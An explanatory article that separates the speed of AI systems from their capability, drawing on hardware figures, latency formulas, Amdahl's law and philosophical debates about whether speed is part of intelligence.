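# Clock speed, latency and capability in AI systems

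## Clock speed, latency, throughput and capability defined

The speed of an AI system is how quickly it produces results. Its capability is which tasks it can do, and how well, given enough time. People easily confuse the two, partly because "quick" can mean "clever", and partly because many arguments about future AI start from speed. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people because transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times at most. Whether hardware speed also limits how intelligent a mind can be is a separate question, and it mixes up several kinds of speed.

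A commercial product from August 2026 helps to separate these terms because it offers one model at two speeds. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's most capable model at the time, at up to 750 tokens per second. A *token* is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or produces. OpenAI says the service is up to 14 times as fast as its Standard service, which implies about 54 tokens per second on Standard. The fast version runs on different hardware, chips made by Cerebras, but Cerebras (2026) reports that it uses the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), numerical precision and reasoning settings.

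Suppose an engineer gives this model the logs of a web service that crashed and asks what went wrong. The model writes 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning before the answer, and pauses halfway through for a minute while a test runs. Assume the slow hardware generates about 50 tokens per second and the fast hardware about 750.

*Latency* is the time between asking for a result and having it. The word can refer to one step, which is a fiftieth of a second per token on the slow hardware, or to the whole answer, which takes minutes. *Wall-clock time* is time as measured by a clock outside the system, such as the one on the engineer's wall. *Thinking speed* is the number of sequential tokens per second that one running copy of a model produces, so here it is 50 or 750. (A token is not a thought, of course. A model that rambles can have a high thinking speed and get nowhere.)

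*Throughput* is the total work a system finishes per second across everything it does at once. If the slow hardware serves a thousand engineers simultaneously, its throughput is 50,000 tokens per second, but each engineer waits as long as before. Buying more of the same hardware mostly shortens the queue. Cerebras notes that adding GPUs, the graphics processors that run most large AI models, can raise throughput without making any single response faster.

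*Clock speed* is the number of cycles a processor completes per second. In each cycle, its circuits advance by one small operation. Clock speed is very different from thinking speed, because producing one token takes an enormous number of operations and a lot of data movement. Cerebras attributes its advantage over GPUs to memory. Its chips hold the weights beside the circuits that use them, whereas a GPU has to fetch them from separate memory chips for every token. Clock speed can still matter. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that the company's next system gives each user twice the tokens per second from the same chip design, partly by running it at a higher clock frequency.

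### Why an answer takes the time it takes

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. It takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The system therefore cannot choose the 5,000th token until it has chosen the 4,999 before it.

Each token is a *serial step*, a step that cannot begin until the one before it has finished. A problem's *serial depth* is the smallest number of serial steps that will solve it, however many processors are available. A system may take far more serial steps than that. For example, one processor takes about a thousand steps to add up a thousand numbers, but many processors adding them in pairs take only about ten rounds (adapted from Sandberg, 2018, *There is plenty of time at the bottom*).

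The wait for a whole answer then comes to

T = nτ + w

where T is the wall-clock time, n the number of serial steps, τ (tau) the time per step, and w the time spent waiting for tools, people or experiments. On the slow hardware τ is 1/50 of a second, so the 10,000 tokens take 200 seconds. With the minute of waiting, the engineer has the diagnosis after 260 seconds. On the fast hardware the tokens take 13.3 seconds and the diagnosis arrives after 73.3. Thinking became 15 times faster and the answer came about 3.5 times sooner. The test run, which used to be 23% of the wait, is now 82% of it.

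In the formula, w includes only time that holds up the next step, so a test that runs while the model carries on reasoning adds nothing to it. If ten copies of the model work side by side, n counts only the tokens in the longest chain of dependent steps. The formula also leaves out the delay before the first token, while the system reads the question. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the documentation for a similar service, treats this delay separately from output speed. The service produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second, but that gain is not aimed at the time to the first token. Leaving out the delay hardly matters for one long answer, but it matters more for an agent that returns to the model hundreds of times during a job.

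### Amdahl's law

The gap between 15 and 3.5 is an instance of *Amdahl's law*: if only a fraction f of a job speeds up, the whole job can never run more than 1/(1−f) times faster. The full formula, as Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, state it, is

overall speedup = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

where f is the fraction of the original time that the improvement affects and S is how much faster that part becomes. It follows directly from T = nτ + w. The thinking takes up a fraction f = nτ/(nτ + w) of the original wait. Divide that part by S, leave the rest alone, and the new wait is 1 − f + f/S of the old one. For the engineer f is 200/260, or 0.77, and S is 15, which gives 3.5 again. Hardware of infinite speed would bring the figure only to 4.3, since the minute of testing remains.

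The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. In a paper that contains no equations, Amdahl (1967) argued that building one faster processor was a better bet than connecting many. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence, and that programmers might halve this share but would hardly cut it to a third. This limited the speedup to five to seven times, however many processors shared the rest. Even a program that is 99% parallel runs only 91 times faster on 1,024 processors, according to Hill and Marty's figures.

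In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), Cerebras reports that the fast version of the model completed GDPval, a set of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, 5.6 times sooner from start to finish than the standard version, although it produced tokens up to 14 times faster. If tokens came 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that producing them had taken about 88% of the original time, and that no hardware for the model, however fast, could have sped up these tasks by more than a factor of about 8.7. Cerebras was testing its own product, and the average token speedup was quite possibly below 14, which would make both the tokens' share of the original time and the maximum speedup higher.

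The same announcement includes a more eye-catching comparison that is much harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol on the fast hardware answered the 2,500 questions of a difficult academic exam in about 11 hours, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours. The two models ran in different software set-ups and may well write different numbers of tokens per question. Since n, τ and w could all differ between the two runs, the sevenfold difference in time cannot be attributed to the chips.

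### The same answer, sooner

The engineer's diagnosis should be equally sound on either machine, because a model with the same weights and precision assigns essentially the same probabilities to the next token at every step, so the same range of answers is as likely as before. (Two runs will still differ in wording, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random.) This reasoning is stronger support than the quality scores. Cerebras reports no loss of quality on GDPval, but it describes the tasks as a "quality-matched sample", and tasks chosen because quality matched can't be used to test whether quality was lost. Anthropic, which offers its fast mode on Claude Fable 5.2 among other models, also says that the model is the same and its quality unchanged.

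A faster model in a product range can be less capable than a slower one, even though running the same model on faster hardware doesn't have to make it worse. For example, when OpenAI released the very fast GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark in February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked it and the regular GPT-5.3 Codex to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The regular model was much slower but drew a much better pelican. A single drawing from each is weak evidence about either model.

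*Test-time compute*, the computation spent on answering a question as opposed to training the model, is also the same in both of the engineer's runs, at 10,000 tokens. The two systems differ in *capability under a deadline*, meaning which tasks a system can do, and how well, within a fixed wall-clock time. If the engineer needs the diagnosis within two minutes, the minute of testing leaves time for 3,000 tokens on the slow hardware and 45,000 on the fast hardware. If the problem requires 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the fast system solves it, while the slow one has to stop early or guess.

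### Two meanings of "clock speed bounds intelligence"

The claim that clock speed bounds intelligence could mean that a slow machine cannot compute certain things at all, or that it cannot compute them by a given time. People who argue about the claim often mix up the two meanings.

Clock speed does not affect what a machine can compute at all. The standard model of computation is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite list of rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, the machine's current state and the symbol in front of it completely determine its behaviour at any moment. The definition does not specify how long a step lasts. Turing also proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other, given a description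 of it. Turing (1950) concluded in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that, leaving speed aside, one digital computer with the right program can do the work of all the others.

A slow computer can imitate a fast one by computing each of its states in turn. Between two cycles, the fast computer's entire state is a finite list of numbers, the contents of its memory and circuits, and a fixed rule determines the next list from the current one. The slow computer can store the list, apply the rule, store the new list and repeat. If it needs 100 of its own steps for each step of the fast computer, and each of its steps takes 10,000 times as long, it needs a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the same result the fast computer reaches in one second.

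The slow machine needs enough memory to hold the list. A pocket calculator cannot run GPT-5.6 Sol, however long anyone waits, because it has too little memory. The argument also holds only if the machine has its whole input at the start. If it has to respond to a world that changes while it computes, the slow machine falls behind, receives different inputs from the fast one, and from then on performs a different computation.

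At one token per year, the engineer's diagnosis would take 10,000 years to arrive but would be just as good. Speed does limit what a machine can compute by a given time, so it is fair to object that an ability is worth little if nobody lives to see the result. With a deadline D, the formula gives n ≤ (D − w)/τ, so the time per step limits how many serial steps fit. Sandberg mentions weather forecasts as a computation that used to take years and now takes hours, a speedup that made the results useful. How much this limit restricts an intelligent machine depends on how small τ can get, how many serial steps hard problems need, and how much of the time goes to w.

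In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three ways a mind could greatly surpass a human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* compares them to ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. These roughly correspond to latency, throughput and capability, though the fit is imperfect. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry by Pablo and Leo, says that Bostrom's quality superintelligence must also be at least as fast as a human mind. The guide adds that one very fast mind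 can work through a group's separate tasks in turn, while a group cannot speed up a chain of dependent steps in the same way. Bostrom thought that each of the three could eventually create the others, so they differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can eventually bring about. On that view, a mind whose only advantage was speed could still build one with better ideas, once it had completed the serial steps and waiting that the work required.

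## How processor speed relates to the speed of machine thought

The popular argument that machines will think millions of times faster than people starts from two measurements. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern chip completes about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. That ratio applies to thinking speed only if one clock cycle moves a machine's thinking forward about as far as one spike, a neuron's electrical pulse, moves a person's. People usually leave this premise unstated.

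Yudkowsky and Soares are more careful about that premise, because their factor of 10,000 already allows 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. The allowance makes most sense as 1,000 operations in sequence. Imitating a neuron may take far more than 1,000 transistors, but transistors that switch simultaneously add no time. On that reading the allowance looks fairly generous, since a chip can multiply two numbers in about eight cycles. Their estimate applies to hardware that someone could build to imitate neurons, so it is little guide to how fast existing AI systems think.

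### Erdil's calculation

The AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected that a GPU does nothing useful in a single cycle. His example was NVIDIA's A100, which runs at 1.41 billion cycles per second. Fetching a number from the L1 cache, the store of data closest to the arithmetic circuits, takes about 30 cycles, and fetching one from the larger L2 cache takes 200 to 350. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, which combines tables of numbers. Starting each piece of work adds further delay, so even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or 6,300 cycles. One large enough to keep the arithmetic circuits busy takes at least 100 microseconds.

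A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Erdil assumed about 100 layers, each with two sequential multiplications. At 100 microseconds each, these 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 sequential tokens per second. Each token then takes about 28 million clock cycles, which more than cancels the factor of ten million.

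Erdil estimated that 50 tokens is roughly 20 words, while a person typing quickly produces one word a second. But he thought total computation was a better basis for comparison. He estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as the best AI chip of the time, and that the brain could run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Someone objected in reply that the figure for the brain measures the work of simulating a brain, whereas a chip's rating measures results the chip delivers.

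The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that each multiplication takes 100 microseconds. It takes that long when it uses the chip efficiently, but an operator who cares more about speed can split it into small pieces across many chips. If each multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds instead, all 200 take 0.9 milliseconds and the ceiling rises to about 1,100 tokens per second, not counting the time the chips spend exchanging results.

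### A circuit for every connection

In the discussion under Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed a machine that copies the brain's layout by giving every weight its own multiplying circuit. A GPU reuses the same circuits for one batch of weights after another. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many multiplying circuits as there are in an H100, the A100's successor. The engineer estimated that the machine would run one to two million times faster than a brain whose neurons take 1,000 steps a second.

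Erdil answered that the speed of light would limit the clock rate. A chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock could not keep the chip in step at more than about 300,000 cycles per second, which is 300 times the brain's assumed rate. The engineer replied that nobody would use a single clock, and that thousands of separate chips linked by optical fibre could each run at full speed. Using separate chips helps throughput much more than latency, because a token must still pass through every layer and the signals must still cover the distance.

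Erdil's imagined chip is also far larger than the engineer's. At the H100's size per circuit, the 175-billion-weight machine would cover about 310 square metres, or a square 18 metres on a side. Light crosses that distance in 59 nanoseconds, so even a single clock could run at 17 million cycles per second, 17,000 times the brain's assumed rate. The limit depends on how large a machine a human-level mind needs, which nobody knows. The engineer conceded that companies would not build such a machine soon, because they earn more from the same silicon and power with slower, shared hardware.

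In February 2026, Willison tried a chip from the Canadian startup Taalas that implements a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, in custom hardware. The model dates from 2024 and has eight billion weights, and the chip runs it at 17,000 tokens per second. Taalas had compressed the weights to between three and six bits each.

### Speeds in 2026

Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second was reasonable for its time, but some services are now much faster. GPT-5.6 Sol runs at 750 tokens per second, 15 times as fast. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports an independent measurement of 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU-based cloud service and 23 times the median, which implies about 146 tokens per second for the fastest and about 43 for the median, still close to Erdil's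 figure.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical large model, 2024 estimate | NVIDIA A100 | 50 | Erdil |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6, a trillion weights | Cerebras | 981 | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model | Cerebras | over 1,200 | Willison |
| Llama 3.1 8B, eight billion weights | Taalas | 17,000 | Willison |

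GPUs have also become faster at running AI models. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a service that runs GPT-6 Astra on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times its Standard speed. OpenAI used its own models to improve the service's software.

### Where the time goes

Erdil later built a fuller account of latency for the research organisation Epoch AI. *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of that work, divides the time for one pass through a model into four parts: arithmetic, reading the weights from memory into the arithmetic circuits, transferring data between GPUs, and fixed delays. The fixed delays are the time a GPU takes to start an operation or coordinate with other GPUs, however little data is involved. One common way of combining results across eight H100s takes 30 microseconds even for a single byte.

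The speed of memory reads limits how fast a chip can produce tokens. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and reads 3.3 terabytes per second, so it needs 24 milliseconds to read its entire memory. If a model's weights fill that memory and the chip must read them all for every token, it cannot produce more than about 42 tokens per second. The arithmetic takes much less time. The memory holds 40 billion weights at two bytes each, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. An H100 can do 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so it finishes them in 0.08 milliseconds. Because the chip reads and calculates at the same time, doubling the speed of its arithmetic circuits would save almost no time.

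The same calculation applies to a phone. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) considers an eight-billion-weight model, stored at half a byte per weight, on a phone whose memory delivers 77 gigabytes per second. The phone can produce at most about 19 tokens per second, whatever the rated speed of its AI processor.

Dividing the weights among several GPUs shortens the reading time, since all of them read at once. But the GPUs must then combine their partial results several times in each layer before any of them can continue. Erdil (2025), in the paper *Inference economics of language models*, captures this trade-off in a simplified formula:

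τ = 2a(√G − 1) + m/G

Here τ is the time per token, G the number of GPUs, and m the time one GPU would take to read all the weights. The time spent on exchanges between GPUs depends on a, the number of layers times the exchanges per layer times the delay of one hop. The square root appears because the GPUs form a grid and each exchange involves only one row or column.

For Llama 3 70B, an 80-layer model with 70 billion weights, m is about 42 milliseconds. With four exchanges per layer and a microsecond per hop, a is 0.32 milliseconds. The best number of GPUs is 26, which gives about 234 tokens per second. Adding more GPUs would make the model slower, because the extra exchanges would take more time than the shared reading saves. Cerebras describes the same crossover when explaining why it avoids splitting layers across GPUs.

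Calculus gives the general result. The best number of GPUs is (m/a)^(2/3), and the shortest time per token is approximately

τ ≈ 3 a^(2/3) m^(1/3)

Since m is the size of the model divided by memory bandwidth (how much data the memory delivers per second), speed rises with the cube root of bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes the model about 26% faster. Model size matters more because it affects both terms, as larger models have more weights to read and more layers. If the number of layers grows as the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in one well-known family of models, speed falls with the square root of size, so a model with four times as many weights runs half as fast.

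The rule fits the evidence well for such a crude rule. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, took at best 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. From the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. Chips from the company Groq have about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The rule predicts that this should make them 2.9 times faster, and Erdil found that they were two to three times faster.

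Clock speed does not appear in the rule. It affects some of the fixed delays and the speed of arithmetic, which is rarely the bottleneck here. It matters more when a chip keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory, because that memory delivers a fixed amount of data per cycle. In one hypothetical chip studied by Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) in *Efficient LLM Inference*, the memory delivers 512 bytes per cycle to each of 128 units, so a faster clock increases memory bandwidth. This helps explain how Cerebras could gain speed by raising the clock frequency of its next system.

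### Keeping the weights on the chip

Cerebras makes a single chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among 900,000 processing cores. The memory delivers 21 petabytes per second, more than 6,000 times an H100's rate, and could in principle be read in full in about two microseconds. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next.

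At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds. Even a model that filled fifty wafers would need only about a tenth of a millisecond to read its weights at the advertised rate. Most of the 1.3 milliseconds must therefore go to something else, such as arithmetic, communication within and between wafers, or reading the stored record of the conversation.

Communication is the main obstacle for GPUs as well. Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA calculated how fast models could run if 128 chips could combine their results in 1.5 microseconds. With memory much like that of current GPUs, Llama 3 70B would reach about 2,100 tokens per second, nine times Erdil's figure. Even then, under their assumptions, communication would take about 0.36 of the roughly 0.5 milliseconds per token. They concluded that hardware could easily pass 2,000 tokens per second, but that 10,000 would require smaller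 models, shorter contexts or better algorithms.

Algorithms such as speculative decoding can also reduce the number of passes. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, because it can read many tokens at once as easily as one. The large model accepts each guess with a probability that depends on how likely it was to choose that token itself. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. Each possible answer therefore has the same probability as it would if the large model worked alone. If the large model accepts 80% of guesses, Erdil's formula gives about 3.4 tokens per pass from five guesses. Guessing also takes time, so in practice the speed roughly doubles.

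### Why a larger model is slower

A model's weights hold what it learned in training, and among models built and trained in similar ways, the larger ones are usually more capable. Larger models also have more weights for the hardware to read for every token. In a talk, *Serving Intelligence*, Karu Sankaralingam, one of Davies's co-authors, gives calculated speeds for two sizes of Llama 3. On eight chips, the 70-billion-weight model runs at 381 tokens per second and the 405-billion-weight model at 80. On 128 chips, the speeds are about 2,100 and 780. The larger model has 5.8 times as many weights. It is 4.8 times slower on the small system, where reading the weights takes most of the time, and 2.7 times slower on the large one, close to the 2.4 that the square-root rule predicts.

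Model designers can weaken this link. A "mixture of experts" model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. Kimi K2 has a trillion weights but uses about 43 billion at a time, and Sankaralingam calculates that it could generate 2,600 tokens per second on 128 chips, faster than the 70-billion-weight Llama. Much of this advantage disappears when many people share the hardware, because their tokens use different experts. If each token uses a random sixteenth of the experts, 64 simultaneous users will together use about 98% of the experts at every step.

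### The price of speed

Sharing a GPU among users nevertheless makes language models affordable. Once a GPU has fetched some weights, it can apply them to many users' tokens before fetching the next ones, a practice called batching. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that an A100 running a seven-billion-weight model for one person produces at most about 145 tokens per second, while its arithmetic circuits could handle on the order of 10,000. On an H100, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long at about 300 users. In the simplest analysis, adding users up to that number doesn't slow anyone down.

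Solmaz (2026), in *Write-up of Reiner Pope's Lecture*, reports that Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, compared batching to a train timetable. A new batch departs about every 20 milliseconds, full or not, and a request that misses one waits for the next. The interval matches the time a GPU needs to read its entire memory, which has stayed near 20 milliseconds through many generations because capacity and bandwidth grew together. This may well be why so many ordinary services run at around 50 tokens per second.

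Faster output requires smaller batches or more chips per user, and both raise the cost. In Davies and colleagues' calculations, 128 chips running the 405-billion-weight Llama can generate 776 tokens per second for a single user. When fully loaded, the same chips give each user 28 tokens per second but produce 337,000 in total, over 400 times as many. According to Sankaralingam, accepting 5 to 10% less speed near the top of the range makes the system about five times as efficient.

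Waiting longer saves much less because, besides the weights, the hardware must reread a stored record of each conversation for every token, and users cannot share that record. Erdil calculated that Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, requires reading 36 gigabytes of this record per token in a conversation of 100,000 tokens. With more than about seven such conversations in a batch, the records take longer to read than the weights.

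Prices follow costs only loosely. Willison noted in February 2026 that Anthropic charged six times the normal price to run Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times faster. Appwrite's *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* describes a similar speedup from OpenAI's Fast mode for twice the price. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model documentation also lists Fast mode at double the standard rate, and the Batch and Flex services at half.

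### The brain's slow, parallel design

The brain does not have to move data between memory and a processor. Each synapse, the junction between two neurons, both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. A neuron receives signals through roughly a thousand synapses, and billions of neurons work at once, but each step is slow. If someone reacts to an event in 300 milliseconds, neurons firing 200 times a second have time for at most about 60 spikes in a row, and fewer once the time signals spend in the nerves is subtracted. The brain therefore has to do a huge number of things at once, over very few steps. This design probably suits the brain's energy supply of about 20 watts, compared with 700 for an H100.

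At 750 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol completes a pass in 1.3 milliseconds, about 200 times faster than a human reaction. By Erdil's ratio of words to tokens, it writes 300 words per second, while a fast typist writes one. Neither measure is good, since people think faster than they type and a token is a small piece of work. By both, though, the fastest version of a frontier model is a few hundred times faster than a person, far less than the 10,000 times given by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their figure is for what hardware could do, so it may still prove right.

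### Physical limits

Language models can still be made faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists ways to do so, including simpler models, weights built into the circuits, higher clock speeds with better cooling, and chips that compute with light. Its author guesses that together these could cut one programming task from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. Physics limits how much faster models can get.

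Signal speed is one limit. Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so at three billion cycles per second no signal can travel more than 10 centimetres in one cycle. Suppose a model has 100 layers, with three data exchanges per layer, each taking a microsecond. The exchanges alone take 0.3 milliseconds per token, which caps speed at about 3,300 tokens per second, no matter how fast the memory is. Light could make a round trip across a three-metre machine in 20 nanoseconds. If each exchange took only that long, the cap would be about 170,000 tokens per second. Most of the present delay therefore comes from engineering, but the last 20 nanoseconds can be reduced only by making the machine smaller.

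Heat makes shrinking difficult. In the discussion of Erdil's post, another reply argued that chips can run much faster than brains because they can handle about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, 100,000 times the brain's 0.01. By Erdil's estimates, however, an H100 uses 35 times as much energy per operation as the brain, which cuts the advantage to a factor of a few thousand. Engineers also cool chips as thin slices, and a solid block at that power density would overheat. Spreading the circuits out solves the heat problem but makes signals travel further. Better energy efficiency would ease both problems, and there is plenty of room for improvement. Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, known as Landauer's limit, while an H100 uses over 200 million times that on each arithmetic operation, though each operation involves many bits.

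In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to pass through at most 2E/πħ distinct states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, given by E = mc², it would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits. Light would take a third of a nanosecond to cross it, and each bit could change about ten billion times in that period, so its parts would have to work almost independently. A line of reasoning that needed a signal to cross the computer at every step could advance only about three billion steps per second, roughly the clock speed of a desktop computer.

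## Whether speed is part of intelligence

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether thinking a few hundred times faster than a person makes a machine more intelligent. Some define intelligence as the quality of what a mind produces and treat speed as a separate matter. Others consider speed part of intelligence, because a mind that always reacts too late can't act intelligently. Everyday judgments support both views, since people use "quick" as a compliment but don't think less of a theorem because its author spent seven years on the proof.

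### A measure without a clock

The clearest example of the first view is a formula. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to them with observations and rewards, such as a game or a puzzle. Their measure is

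Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which can never exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. A ten-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K in every case.

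Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence has no term for time in seconds. The agent and the environment take turns, and the environment does nothing until the agent has acted. The agent is a rule that turns the history so far into a choice of action, so a fast computer and a slow one running the same program are the same agent and get the same score. One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game of guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads up. In their informal description, the player has to guess before the coins settle, which leaves about a second. The formal version has no such deadline, so taking a year over each guess would not lower the player's score.

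The measure does give higher scores to agents that learn in fewer turns. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent earns a reward each time it switches between two actions, and the reward halves every turn. If an agent takes ten turns to notice the pattern, only about a thousandth of the total reward is left. They call fast learners of this kind "data efficient".

Some definitions of intelligence mention time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter thought that adding such limits was "either superfluous, or wrong". The limits are superfluous if every real machine has them anyway, and wrong because it would be odd to deny that a machine was intelligent if it ran on a newly discovered, vastly more powerful kind of computer. People also wouldn't call a rat with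 human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

The rat is a good argument against dividing intelligence by the resources a mind uses. It is a much weaker argument against deadlines, because a deadline only requires the action to arrive in time and gives no credit for having a small brain. The word "superfluous" is also too strong, because a machine's real limits can affect its score only if slowness is penalized, and this formula allows unlimited time for each action. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every possible environment and every possible future before each action, and that no computer could run.

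### Dennett's argument

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that speed matters to intelligence in a reply to the philosopher John Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's 1980 thought experiment, in which he sits alone in a room and follows a computer program for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. His replies convince the people outside that the room contains a Chinese speaker, although he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, and that the brain has causal powers that a program lacks.

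Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, rejected that conclusion but thought a similar-sounding claim might be true. Perhaps no digital computer could control the swift, intelligent behaviour of a normal human being, simply because none could run the right program fast enough. If so, the special power of the brain's biochemistry would be its speed.

Dennett began with *Flatland*, a Victorian novel about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A sceptic had objected that such beings were impossible because, in two dimensions, nobody can wire each of five things to all the others without two wires crossing. Dennett answered that signals could take turns at the crossings, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could then compute anything a solid one can, but more slowly. He argued that the delay matters because speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that cannot work out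 what is happening around it in time to look after itself is not "practically intelligent", however complex its brain.

In this argument, a mind's speed matters only relative to the events it has to respond to. If those events happened a hundred times more slowly, the mind could also run a hundred times more slowly and lose nothing. Dennett imagined two machines running the same program, one a million times slower than the other. In one sense they have the same capabilities, since they compute the same function. But only the fast one could guide a body through the world, so he suggested that people might call it a mind but not the slow one.

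Dennett also said that if he ever saw something as clever as the *Star Wars* robot C-3PO moving about in real time, he would bet that an organic brain was controlling it. He cited the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a rate Sejnowski doubted the electronics of the time could match. A single H100 GPU now performs about that many, though Dennett acknowledged that the true figure for the brain might be far higher. His conceptual argument doesn't depend on the bet.

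That argument is closer to Legg and Hutter's position than it looks. All three judge a system by what it does, and all three dismiss Searle's worry about an inner understanding that makes no difference to behaviour. They part ways over whether the world waits. Dennett's case leans heavily on the word "practically", since the slow twin's program is as good as ever and what it lacks is a world slow enough to use it in. He mentioned patients with Parkinson's disease whose brains may be normal except for being terribly slow. The condition is just as crippling if it is only a change of pace, he wrote, but he stopped short of calling the patients less intelligent. (Dennett later complained in the *New York Review of Books* that Searle had never replied to the article.)

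### A test in real time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn Legg and Hutter's definition into a test that a person, an ape or a machine could take. They questioned how a very slow agent could be as intelligent as a very quick one that achieves the same result. They argued that ignoring time makes building an intelligent system look easier than it is, because trying every possibility in turn would then be good enough.

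Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also gave the opposing view from psychology, which separates tests of speed from tests of potential. It counts intelligence tests as tests of potential, because less intelligent people can't solve many hard problems however long they have. They thought this reasoning was probably right, but that time and intelligence were still related. A system that quickly finds a reasonable action, and improves on it given more time, seems more adaptable than one that produces nothing useful for a long time.

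Adding a clock turned out to be tricky. Suppose an agent has a fixed time D in an environment where each action earns between −1 and 1 and random behaviour earns 0 on average. If the score is the total reward, a fast agent that is barely better than random can win by acting extremely often. Using the average reward per action solves that problem, but then an agent can act at random until it gets lucky and stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore averaged only the first n* rewards, where

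n* = n · t/D, rounded down

Here n is the number of actions the agent completed and t is the time of its last action. An agent that takes 20 actions in the first 30 minutes of an hour and then stops is judged only on its first ten, so an agent that stops after a lucky streak is likely to lose credit for it.

Suppose an agent averages 0 for its first 20 actions, while it learns how an environment works, and earns 1 for every action after that. If it completes only 20 actions in the hour, the formula gives it a score of 0. On hardware 100 times faster, it completes 2,000 actions and scores 0.99. An agent that knew what to do from the start would score 1 at either speed. Slowness therefore lowers the score mainly when the agent has something to learn.

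The two researchers let the tester adjust the weight given to speed, and two of the four tests in their paper ignore time. They also considered a simpler fix for Legg and Hutter's measure, in which observations keep arriving while the agent does nothing. Someone would then have to choose the interval between observations, which could be a nanosecond or a thousand years, and choosing a few seconds would tie a measure meant for every kind of mind to human pace. Dennett's point about relative speed leads to the same difficulty.

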